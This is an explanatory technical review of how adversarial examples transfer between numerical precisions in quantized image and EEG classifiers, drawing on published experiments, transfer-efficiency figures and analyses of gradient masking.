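# Adversarial Examples Across Numerical Precisions and the Robustness of Networks with Switchable Bit Widths

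## What are quantized networks, adversarial examples and switchable bit widths?

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers and computing with them in few bits, often eight or fewer, instead of the 32-bit floating point common in training. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a network misclassifies because an attacker has altered it in a way a person would hardly notice. A network with switchable bit widths keeps a single set of weights and runs it at 8, 4 or 2 bits as needed, so an attacker may compute the alteration at one precision while the network classifies the image at another.

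A neural network computes with weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed, and activations, which are the intermediate results each layer computes from the input and passes to the next. A network that stores both as 32-bit floating-point numbers runs at full precision. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, report that going from 32 to 8 bits reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

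### Rounding to a grid

Uniform quantization, which rounds to evenly spaced values, is the de facto method according to *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021), because it is simple and maps well onto ordinary hardware. For a weight w and a bit width b, the signed version is

Q(w) = s · clip(round(w/s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1).

Dividing the weight by the step s expresses it in units of the grid. Rounding picks the nearest integer, clipping moves any integer beyond the two limits to the nearer limit, and multiplying by s restores the original scale. With b bits there are 2^b possible integers, so 8 bits allow 256 and 2 bits allow only four (−2, −1, 0 and 1).

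The step depends on the range the grid must cover and the number of bits. If the grid reaches down to −1, the step s is 1/128 at 8 bits and 1/2 at 2 bits, and three example weights take the following quantized values.

| Weight | Integer at 8 bits | Value at 8 bits | Integer at 2 bits | Value at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 38 | 0.297 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.62 | −79 | −0.617 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.90 | 115 | 0.898 | 1 (clipped from 2) | 0.5 |

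At 8 bits no weight moves by more than 0.004. At 2 bits the weights 0.30 and 0.90 become the same number. Rounding alone can shift a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.25 at 2 bits, so the shift of 0.40 in the last row comes from clipping. A wider range reduces clipping but makes the step coarser, so setting the range means balancing the two errors. The choice matters at low bit widths. Nagel and colleagues rounded only the activations of ResNet18, a common image classifier, to 4 bits. With a range running from the smallest to the largest value, accuracy on the ImageNet photographs fell from 69.68% to 18.82%. With a range that minimized the mean squared error, it fell to 31.40%.

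Weights and activations need separate quantizers. An engineer can round the weights once and store the result, but the activations change with every input, so the device must round them as it runs, using a range estimated beforehand from a few batches of sample data. Many activations are also never negative, and for these an unsigned grid from 0 to 2^b − 1 avoids wasting values on negative numbers. The usual shorthand for 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations is W4A8. The distinction also matters for attacks, because the attacker's alteration enters through the input and travels through the activations. For this reason, *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) concentrated on activation quantization.

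### Quantizing after training, or during it

Post-training quantization rounds a trained network without retraining it, using at most a small unlabelled sample to set ranges and choose how to round. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding in the forward pass, the computation from input to output, so that the network learns weights that lose little accuracy when rounded. It needs labelled data and more computing time. At moderate bit widths, post-training quantization is usually enough. Nagel and colleagues' post-training pipeline kept ResNet18's accuracy at 69.60% with 8-bit weights and activations, and at 68.62% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. With both at 4 bits, simple rounding without the pipeline's other repairs reduced accuracy to 9.62%, and quantization-aware training from that starting point raised it to 68.41%.

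The simulation runs on ordinary floating-point hardware. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method in *Nearly Lossless Adaptive Bit Switching*. A node in each layer quantizes a number and immediately converts it back, so the result is still a floating-point number but lies on the quantization grid.

Training through such a node is difficult. A network learns by following the gradient, which describes how the loss (the measure of error) changes when each weight changes a little. The graph of rounding is a staircase. In the 2-bit example, a weight of 0.30 could move to 0.31 or 0.40 and still round to 0.5, so the loss would not change and the slope is zero. The output changes only at the edges of the stairs, where it jumps and has no slope. Rounding therefore has zero gradient almost everywhere, and if training used this gradient as is, the weights would have no signal to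 learn from.

The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass rounds as usual; the backward pass, which computes the gradients, treats rounding as if it were the identity and sets its derivative to 1. Together with the clipping this gives

∂Q/∂w = 1 if w lies between the lowest and highest grid values, and 0 otherwise.

At 2 bits, then, the weights 0.30 and −0.62 receive a gradient, but 0.90 receives none because it is above the top value of 0.5. Training keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and adds small corrections to it until the weight rounds to a different quantized value. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits this gradient estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, in which it was used for neurons with a hard threshold. The paper notes that the estimator is biased. It has the right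 sign for a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed through several layers.

An attack on a quantized network also needs gradients to pass back through the rounded activations to the input, but rounding is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Lin and colleagues used the straight-through estimator for this purpose too. An attack that used the zero gradients would fail whether or not the network was robust.

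### What an attack is and how to measure one

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example for an image x as an image x′ that is close to x but that the network assigns to a class other than the true one. Researchers usually limit the distance with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. A common budget is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness, which becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, when pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

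Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search within the budget. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made familiar, each step computes

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where L is the loss, θ the weights, y the true label and α the step size. Training changes the weights to lower the loss; the attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The sign function discards the size of the slope, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left the budget to its edge. Take a pixel of brightness 100, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Four steps upward bring it to 108, and a fifth would make 110, which Π cuts back to 108.

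Mądry and colleagues started the search at a random point within the budget. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They therefore treated PGD as about the strongest attack that uses only gradients, a conjecture they supported with experiments but did not prove.

The score that counts is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack:

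robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ M(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ].

Here M is the network, A is the attack, N is the number of test inputs, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result depends on both the network and the attack. One network that Mądry and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20, all at ε = 8. Its true robustness can be no higher than 45.8%, and a better attack might produce an even lower score.

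That network had gone through adversarial training, which writes the contest between attacker and defender as one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the worst alteration δ within the budget. The outer minimization trains the network on whatever the attack finds. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, replaces the originals with the altered images and updates the weights as usual. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, estimate that 7-step PGD adds seven times the ordinary training time. Training this way also lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 95.2% to 87.3% in Mądry and colleagues' work. But ordinary training offers almost no protection at this budget. Li and colleagues' ordinarily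 trained classifier got 92.15% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

In the same experiments, robustness depended heavily on how the network was quantized. Li and colleagues took an adversarially trained classifier with 46.43% robust accuracy at full precision and rounded its weights and activations to 4 bits after training, which left robust accuracy at 47.84%. When they instead applied 4-bit quantization-aware training with ordinary images to the robust network, robust accuracy fell to 0.10%, while clean accuracy rose from 77.06% to 88.95%. The loss of robustness therefore came far more from the retraining than from the rounding. In networks that had no adversarial training, low precision helped only against very weak attacks. At ε = 1/255, reducing activations from full precision to 2 bits raised robust accuracy by 33.47 percentage points, and reducing weights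 to 2 bits raised it by 7.31, but the benefit disappeared at ε = 8/255.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and how the defence works. If the defence is random, Athalye and colleagues allow the attacker to know the distribution of the random choices but not their outcome. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and has at most the network's outputs for chosen inputs, or a rough idea of its design and training data. The attacker can instead build an adversarial example on a substitute network and rely on transfer, which is when an example made on one network also works on another.

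How well this works depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. With 7-step PGD, its accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack was computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when it was computed on a second copy trained separately in the same way, and only to 86.0% when it was computed on a copy trained only on clean images.

Adversarial examples can also transfer between bit widths within a single network. The attack precision is the bit width at which the attacker computes the example, and the inference precision is the bit width at which the device processes it. An attacker who has every weight may still have to rely on transfer if the device's current bit width is unknown.

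### Why one network runs at several bit widths

The resources available on a phone or a sensor change during the day. Yu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the right balance of speed and accuracy may shift while a network is running, when retraining is not feasible, and that a device may not have enough storage for a separate network at each precision. Das (2026), in *MCAP*, a preprint from a company that builds software for running language models, lists battery state, overheating and competing programs as reasons a device's resources vary from one session to the next. The MCAP system picks a precision for each layer when the model loads. Hardware also differs between devices, and a developer who ships to many chips would rather train once.

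Language models have renewed interest in switchable bit widths. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Any-Rate* that the speed of generating text one word-piece at a time depends mainly on how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory, so the bit width of the weights is the main factor in both delay and energy use. Their method uses one stored model to serve every whole bit width from 2 to 8, with half-bit steps between 2 and 4, though at 2 bits the models keep only 69% of their 16-bit accuracy. *AutoEMatic* (2026) treats precision as adjustable across prompts, layers and phases of inference.

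One set of weights can serve several precisions because the leading bits of a long integer form a shorter one. Yu and colleagues store the weights at 8 bits and drop the last bits to get a lower precision. The result differs slightly from rounding the original weights directly, but at 2 bits the difference is large. Dropping six bits is the same as dividing by 64 and rounding down, which turns the table's integers 38, −79 and 115 into 0, −2 and 1. These represent weights of 0, −1 and 0.5, whereas direct rounding gave 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. *TruncQuant* (2025) presents a training method that preserves accuracy under such truncation. Huang and colleagues divide and then round to the nearest integer, which in this example gives the same values as direct rounding.

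Sharing one set of weights across bit widths is not enough, because a network trained at a single width loses much of its accuracy when run at another. Yu and colleagues therefore trained the network at all the candidate widths together and kept separate normalization statistics for each.

The first question about such a network is whether an adversarial example made at one precision still fools it at another. The versions share their training and differ only in rounding and normalization, so they should be more alike than two separately trained copies, and attacks should transfer easily between them. But at 2 bits, rounding merges weights as different as 0.30 and 0.90, so the 2-bit version may be less similar to the others. The second question is whether switching precision protects the network, especially when the device picks a bit width at random for each prediction, as in random precision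 inference.

Determining whether random precision protects a network requires ruling out gradient masking, in which gradients are a poor guide for the attack even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. A device that picks its precision at random can cause masking because the attacker computes a gradient at one draw and the network answers at another. A failed attack may therefore reflect a poorly estimated gradient rather than real robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, found that seven relied on masking, and broke six of those completely and one in part. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, write that defences which inject random noise into a network often owe most of their apparent robustness to masking. When Lin and colleagues rebuilt an earlier defence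 based on quantized activations, they found severe masking, and the defence did worse than the full-precision network against black-box attacks.

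## Do adversarial examples made at one precision fool the same network at another?

Adversarial examples made at one precision fool the network at another almost always in some experiments and almost never in others, and bit width explains only part of the difference. Some experiments compare a trained network with a rounded copy of itself, while others train a separate network for each bit width, so only the design is the same. Attacks also differ in how far they push an input into the wrong class, and rounding easily undoes a narrow misclassification.

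Measuring transfer takes three accuracies of the target, the network that reads the example: on clean inputs, under an attack computed on the target itself, and under an attack computed elsewhere. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, combine them into a transfer efficiency:

TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct).

If a target classifies 90% of clean images correctly, 30% under the transferred attack and 10% under the direct one, the attacks lower its accuracy by 60 and 80 points, so the efficiency is 60/80, or 0.75. An efficiency of 1 means that examples made at the wrong precision lower accuracy as much as those made at the target's own. The ratio is reliable only if the direct attack is strong, because a direct attack that fails through some flaw in the attack itself makes the efficiency high even when the transfer is mediocre.

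### A separate network for each bit width

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) considered a practical attack in which someone with a known full-precision model tries to fool the compressed version inside a phone or sensor. They trained one full-precision convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. They then trained networks of the same design at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, rounding either the weights alone or both weights and activations. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision network reached 89% accuracy. The low-bit networks reached 87 or 88%, except the one with 1-bit weights and activations, which reached 79%.

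One of their attacks was the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random starting point. They ran it for 100 steps within ε = 0.03 on 1,000 test images. It reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 7% when computed directly on that network. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they tested examples made at one precision on the network at the other.

| Bit width | Full precision to weights-only | Weights-only to full precision | Full precision to weights and activations | Weights and activations to full precision |
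|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% | 64% | 88% |
| 2 | 33% | 34% | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 29% | 30% | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | 27% | 31% | 26% | 32% |

On CIFAR-10, excluding the network with 1-bit weights and activations, the networks correctly classified 20 to 38% of images under transferred attacks, compared with 6 to 11% under direct attacks. This corresponds to a transfer efficiency of roughly 0.6 to 0.85. On SVHN, they correctly classified 49 to 58% under the same transferred attack, compared with 5 to 11% under direct attack. Bernhard and colleagues call the transfer very poor, which describes the SVHN results better than the CIFAR-10 results.

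Between 2 and 4 bits, bit width had little effect on how well adversarial examples transferred, and the differences that did appear did not follow the width. With weights and activations both rounded, examples passed between the 2-bit and 4-bit networks left 20% accuracy in one direction and 26% in the other, while those passed between the 3-bit and 4-bit networks left 33% and 42%. If coarser rounding were the obstacle, the 3-bit and 4-bit networks should have exchanged examples best, because their precisions are close. The 3-bit network was also harder to fool with examples from most of the other networks, which would be expected if chance differences in its training had set it apart.

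The 1-bit row differs from the others. Rounding only the weights to 1 bit left transfer as good as at any other width, so the difference comes from the 1-bit activations. But the 88% in the last column is hard to interpret, because the 1-bit network kept 66% accuracy even when Bernhard and colleagues ran the basic iterative method directly on it. The attack therefore produced few adversarial examples that could transfer. Its weakness also explains why the examples made at full precision, which left 64% accuracy, did as much damage as the direct attack.

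SPSA is a fairer test because it needs no gradient and instead estimates the slope from the network's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. Run directly on the 1-bit network, it cut accuracy to 16%. The same examples left the full-precision network at 81%, and examples made at full precision left the 1-bit network at 64%. Adversarial examples therefore do transfer poorly between full precision and 1-bit activations, at least for networks trained separately.

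In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) ran broader tests on CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, quantizing weights, activations or the input image one at a time. Their main attack was PGD with 40 steps at ε = 8/255. They scored transfer by the share of examples that fooled the source and also fooled the target, counting only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack, so that a network's poor clean accuracy would not distort the comparison.

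For weights and activations, the results varied so much with the dataset and the architecture that Ravikumar and colleagues gave no general recommendation. Coarse inputs clearly reduced transfer. Few adversarial examples transferred between networks that read images at 1 or 2 bits per colour value and the other networks, both under PGD and under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change by optimization. Examples transferred far more easily from the 2-bit-input network to the others than in the opposite direction. A pixel with only four levels changes level only when the attack pushes it across the boundary between two levels, and a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 256 is seldom enough to do that.

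This protection reduces accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision ResNet18 classified 93.3% of them correctly, the 2-bit-input version 88.2% and the 1-bit-input version 78.3%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 55.7% at full precision to 40.3% with 1-bit inputs. Ravikumar and colleagues report that 1-bit inputs raised accuracy under transferred attack by about 9% on CIFAR-10.

Transfer can also be lopsided between networks of the same precision. In the same experiments, two full-precision ResNet18s differed only in the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights in training. Of the Carlini-Wagner examples made on the network trained with stochastic gradient descent, 88.3% transferred to the one trained with Adam, while 14.9% transferred in the other direction.

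### What separate training does on its own

Bernhard and colleagues did not report transfer to a second full-precision network trained in the same way, so we can't tell from their basic iterative or SPSA results how much of the loss comes from rounding. Ravikumar and colleagues ran that control by training ten full-precision copies of each architecture from different random starting weights and testing PGD examples made on one copy against the others.

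On CIFAR-10, 89.9% of the adversarial examples transferred between copies of ResNet18 running at the same precision. Between same-precision copies of VGG11, an older and plainer convolutional design, only 58.6% did, and adding batch normalization raised this to 83.0%. Mądry and colleagues' robust network likewise withstood an attack computed on a separately trained copy better than one computed on the network itself.

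We would therefore expect adversarial examples to transfer imperfectly between a full-precision network and a separately trained 4-bit one even if the lower precision had no effect. The size of the loss depends on the architecture, and the range from VGG11 to ResNet18 covers most of the losses that Bernhard and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 at 2 to 4 bits. The comparison is rough because the two scores are not identical, but it removes much of the reason to attribute those losses to rounding.

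### Rounding one finished network

A cleaner experiment starts from a single trained network. Rehman and Shafique studied decoders that use EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes record on the scalp, to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. They trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, on recordings from nine people with three random seeds each, and made 8-bit versions of both by post-training quantization. For EEGNet, they also continued training from the rounded network while simulating the rounding. They attacked the networks using PGD with 20 steps and five random restarts. The attack perturbed standardized signals, so its budget has no physical unit and cannot be compared with a budget for pixels.

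At ε = 0.005 the results for EEGNet were these.

| Version of EEGNet | Clean accuracy | Direct attack | Attack from full precision | Full-precision network under this version's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% | (same as direct) | (same as direct) |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 22.78% | 22.92% |
| 8-bit, retrained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% | 22.70% | 22.89% |

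An attacker who picked the wrong precision lost about 0.2 percentage points or less. The transfer efficiencies were 0.994 towards the rounded network and 0.997 in the other direction. Retraining made almost no difference, giving 0.995 and 0.997.

The EEGNet figures are limited evidence of transfer because the attack pushed accuracy below 25%, the chance level for four classes, and any sufficiently strong attack would end near the same place. ShallowConvNet is a better test because the direct attack lowered its 8-bit version's accuracy from 57.60% to 42.08%, still well above chance. The transfer efficiency was 0.979 from full precision to 8 bits and 0.996 in reverse, so even in the worse direction the transferred attack lowered accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point less than the direct attack. Deleting half of ShallowConvNet's weights and retraining it reduced the efficiency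 to about 0.90 both ways, although clean accuracy hardly changed.

Rehman and Shafique also compared the gradients that an attacker would follow at the two precisions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Between full precision and 8 bits, the similarity was 0.998 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet. Deleting half the weights lowered it to 0.921 and 0.901.

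All of these experiments were simulated on floating-point hardware. As a check, they ran the rounded networks from one seed on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, and compared its predictions with the simulated ones. The two agreed on 97.8% of attacked inputs for EEGNet and 95.0% for ShallowConvNet. The device could fall back on full precision where needed, and did so in part of EEGNet, so the check covers a mixed-precision deployment rather than pure 8-bit arithmetic.

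### When the same rounding stops an attack

Attacks did not always transfer so easily to 8-bit networks. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, studied networks for microcontrollers, the cheap single-core chips in sensors and appliances. They rounded the weights and activations of three trained full-precision image classifiers to 16-bit integers and, separately, to 8-bit integers. One classifier sorted CIFAR-10 images, one decided whether a photograph contained a person, and one recognised four conditions of coffee plants. Rounding changed the clean accuracy of all three by less than one percentage point.

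They tuned their attacks to push the full-precision network below chance accuracy, then rounded the finished examples and tested the integer networks on them. They measured transfer only in this direction, from full precision to integer. The table shows the remaining accuracy under five of the attacks.

| Attack computed at full precision | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, 16-bit | CIFAR-10, 8-bit | Coffee, full precision | Coffee, 16-bit | Coffee, 8-bit |
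|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% | 2.3% | 8.0% | 40.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest overall change | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 46.2% |
| Elastic-net | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 27.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest peak change | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 9.5% |

Testing only with DeepFool overstates how much 8-bit rounding protects these networks. Rounding nearly restored the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under DeepFool but did little under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks commonly used as a test. The difference was as large for the person detector, which kept 69.9% accuracy at 8 bits under DeepFool and 2.2% under AutoAttack.

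DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest boundary between classes and stops as soon as the network misclassifies it. Its examples therefore lie just past the boundary, and a small disturbance can move them back across it. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool changed each affected value by about 0.001 on average. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 8-bit values, so rounding to 8 bits erases much of the change. AutoAttack's average change was about 0.003, which is enough in many cases for the value to round to the next level.

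Costa and Pinto conclude that how well adversarial examples transfer across precisions depends on the pairing of attack and model. DeepFool's examples left 46.1% accuracy on the 16-bit CIFAR-10 classifier but only 8.0% on the 16-bit coffee classifier. PGD transferred much better to the person detector than to the other two models, but DeepFool and several other attacks transferred badly to it, so a task with only two classes does not seem to be easier to attack across precisions in general. On CIFAR-10 and coffee, the PGD accuracy curves for full precision and 16 bits coincided at every budget, while 8-bit accuracy held up at small budgets and then fell in steps.

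Transfer also depends on the attack when both networks have the same precision. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, the margin by which the wrong class's score must exceed the right one's. When Ravikumar and colleagues set it to 0, only 3.9% of the examples transferred between two separately trained full-precision ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.5% for DeepFool. Raising the confidence to 30 increased the Carlini-Wagner rate to 82.9%, but the overall size of the change to the images grew more than fivefold.

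Bernhard and colleagues saw a related effect on SVHN when they tested adversarial examples made at full precision on 2- to 4-bit networks. Examples from the basic iterative method, limited to ε = 0.03, left these networks with 53 to 55% accuracy. A Carlini-Wagner attack tuned for transfer left them with 23 to 27%, but it changed some pixels by about 0.11. The weaker transfer between precisions was therefore partly due to the limit on the size of the change.

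### Direct attacks that did worse than transferred ones

Costa and Pinto found cases where an attacker who could query an 8-bit network still did better by attacking its full-precision version and transferring the examples. Square Attack changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that raise the network's error. Run directly against the 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, it left 82.3% accuracy, while examples made on the full-precision version left 29.9%. ZOO estimates gradients by shifting one input value slightly and comparing the outputs. Its direct attack left accuracy at 87.5%, the same as on clean images, while its transferred examples left 39.6%.

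A small trial change to the input may leave every rounded value inside the network the same, so the attack gets no information from its query. Adversarial examples still exist, but the full-precision copy is better for finding them. This is gradient masking, and it weakens part of the evidence for Costa and Pinto's claim that 8-bit networks are generally more robust, because that part comes from direct attacks that did worse than their transferred versions. Their other evidence is stronger. Boundary Attack, which uses only the final class and moves along the border between classes, needed a change 3.57 times as large to fool the 8-bit coffee classifier as it needed at full precision.

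Their gradient measurements are harder to accept. They report a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the full-precision coffee classifier and both of its integer versions, in line with the EEG result. For CIFAR-10 and the person detector they report 0.00, even at 16 bits. Attacks should transfer poorly between networks with unrelated gradients, yet PGD worked equally well against the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the CIFAR-10 classifier, and AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 7.1% and 8.0%. Either the similarity they measured poorly predicts where an attack ends up, or something went wrong when they converted the integer networks back to floating point to obtain the gradients. Bernhard and colleagues also found similarities close to 0, but between networks trained separately, where low similarity is less surprising.

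Costa and Pinto then tested whether four methods of training the full-precision network to resist attacks before rounding it, including adversarial training with PGD, would stop the transfer. AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the peak change still transferred. The largest gap caused by rounding under these two attacks grew from 5.6 percentage points, reaching 17.2 on the person detector after adversarial training with PGD.

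### Shared weights and coarse activations

Transfer efficiency makes the EEG results comparable with the early image results. The values below for the separately trained networks are calculated from CIFAR-10 accuracies that Bernhard and colleagues rounded to whole percentages, so the second decimal is uncertain.

| Origin of the low-precision network | What is rounded | Attack | From full precision | To full precision |
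|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, rounded after training | weights and activations, 8 bits | PGD-20 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| EEGNet, rounded and then retrained | weights and activations, 8 bits | PGD-20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ShallowConvNet, rounded after training | weights and activations, 8 bits | PGD-20 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Image network, trained separately | weights and activations, 4 bits | basic iterative | 0.76 | 0.70 |
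| Image network, trained separately | weights and activations, 2 bits | basic iterative | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Image network, trained separately | weights only, 1 bit | basic iterative | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Image network, trained separately | weights and activations, 1 bit | SPSA | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Retraining itself does not explain the drop from the upper rows to the lower ones, because adversarial examples transferred as well with the retrained EEGNet as with the one that had only been rounded. The retrained EEGNet had started from the full-precision weights, whereas the image networks shared only their design and data with their counterparts. The number of bits per weight does not explain the drop either, since with full-precision activations, examples transferred about as well to and from a separately trained network with 1-bit weights as one with 4-bit weights.

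The most likely explanation is that training the networks separately causes most of the loss in transfer down to 2 bits, and that 1-bit activations or very coarse inputs reduce transfer further. However, none of these experiments took one finished network, rounded it to 4 or 2 bits and measured a strong attack in both directions. The EEG results stop at 8 bits, and the image results below 8 bits all come from separately trained networks. The experiments therefore don't show how well attacks transfer within a network with switchable bit widths, which runs a single set of weights at 8, 4 and 2 bits.

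The choice of attack explains the remaining disagreement at 8 bits. PGD and AutoAttack use their perturbation budget to push examples well into the wrong class, while DeepFool and the zero-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack stop as close to the decision boundary as they can. PGD and AutoAttack matter more for judging a defence, since an attacker who knows that the precision may change has no reason to stop near the boundary.

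### Voting among precisions

Both early studies tried to use the failures of transfer as a defence. Bernhard and colleagues let five networks vote, one at full precision and four with weights and activations at 1 to 4 bits. They accepted an answer only if at least four networks agreed for CIFAR-10, or all five for SVHN. The ensemble answered for 87% of clean images on each dataset, and 90% of those answers were correct on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN. When the basic iterative method was used to make adversarial examples on a full-precision network, the ensemble rejected or correctly classified 44% of them on CIFAR-10 and more than 80% on SVHN.

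The networks' votes were less independent than the transfer tables suggest. Of the examples that fooled the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network under a single-step attack, 37% also fooled all four other networks. Bernhard and colleagues concede that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model.

Ravikumar and colleagues chose the members of their ensemble by how badly adversarial examples transferred between them. To attack the ensemble as a whole, they averaged only the signs of the members' gradients, because averaging the gradients themselves works poorly when one network's are much larger than the rest. Under this attack at ε = 0.01, a vote among a full-precision network, a 1-bit-input network and a 2-bit-input network was 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network alone, but only 1.30 times as robust as the 1-bit-input network alone. Most of the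 gain thus came from the coarse inputs, which a single network can use without a vote, though at a lower clean accuracy.

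## Why does an attack survive a change of precision, or fail to?

An adversarial example survives a change of precision if it pushes the source network further into the wrong class than the change can undo. AutoAttack's examples usually do this and DeepFool's usually don't, which explains much of the difference between them on 8-bit networks. Survival also depends on rounding inside the network, which can erase a small perturbation or enlarge a bigger one, and on gradients, which can point in different directions at different precisions. An attack can fail because its gradient is useless, in which case the network is no more robust than before.

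### How far past the boundary

A classifier computes a score for each class, known as a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Let z_{p,j}(x′) be the logit of class j for the altered image x′ at precision p, and let y be the true class. The best wrong class beats the true class by the gap

m_p(x′) = max over j ≠ y of z_{p,j}(x′) − z_{p,y}(x′),

and the network misclassifies the image whenever this gap is positive. Suppose that switching from the attack precision s to the inference precision t moves the gap by at most Δ. Then

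m_t(x′) ≥ m_s(x′) − Δ,

so an example with m_s(x′) > Δ fools the network at both precisions. An example with a smaller gap may still transfer, because the switch can also widen the gap, but nothing guarantees it.

A classifier with three inputs and two classes shows this. Its score is the weighted sum of the inputs, and a positive score means the correct class. The weights are w = (0.60, −0.35, 0.20), and rounding them with a step of 0.25 gives (0.50, −0.25, 0.25). If each input can change by at most ε, the worst alteration lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, each by ε. Rounding doesn't change the signs of the weights, so the same alteration is the worst for both versions. It lowers the full-precision score by 1.15ε and the rounded score by 1.00ε, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.15 and 1.00.

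| Budget ε | Input | Full-precision score | Rounded score | Shift from rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.22 | 0.225 | 0.005 | both correct |
| 0.20 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | −0.01 | +0.025 | 0.035 | fools full precision only |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.65, 0.05) | −0.0675 | −0.025 | 0.0425 | fools both |

At ε = 0.20, the attack fools the full-precision version by a margin of 0.01, but rounding shifts the score by 0.035, which is more than the margin, so the example doesn't transfer. At ε = 0.25, the margin is 0.0675 and the shift is 0.0425, so the attack transfers. The margin grows by 1.15 per unit of ε and the shift by only 0.15, so the attack transfers at every ε above 0.225.

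DeepFool stops with almost no gap, while PGD keeps raising the loss for all its steps and usually ends with a wide one. A version of PGD that halts at the first misclassification gives up this extra gap and should transfer about as badly as DeepFool. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the confidence setting κ controls the gap. The attack minimizes the size of the change plus a constant times

max( z_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x′), −κ ),

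where the first term is the gap with its sign reversed. The attack therefore has no reason to widen the gap beyond κ, which is why raising κ improved transfer so sharply in Ravikumar and colleagues' experiments.

In the example, rounding also moves the decision boundary. The smallest budget that fools the classifier rises from 0.22/1.15, or 0.191, at full precision to 0.225 after rounding. For this input, the rounded version is more robust, even against an attacker who knows the rounded weights. For other inputs, such as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), rounding moves the boundary closer, and the smallest budget falls from 0.457 to 0.450.

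### Small changes vanish and larger ones grow

The example rounds only the weights. When a network also rounds its activations, a change to the input has no effect on an activation until it pushes that activation to another grid value.

Lin and colleagues studied networks that clip activations to the range from 0 to 6 and round them to evenly spaced values. With 3 bits, there are eight of these values, 0.857 apart. If an attack raises an activation from 1.00 to 1.10, both values round to 0.857 and the change disappears. If it raises an activation from 1.25 to 1.35, the rounded value jumps from 0.857 to 1.714, a change more than eight times as large as the original 0.10.

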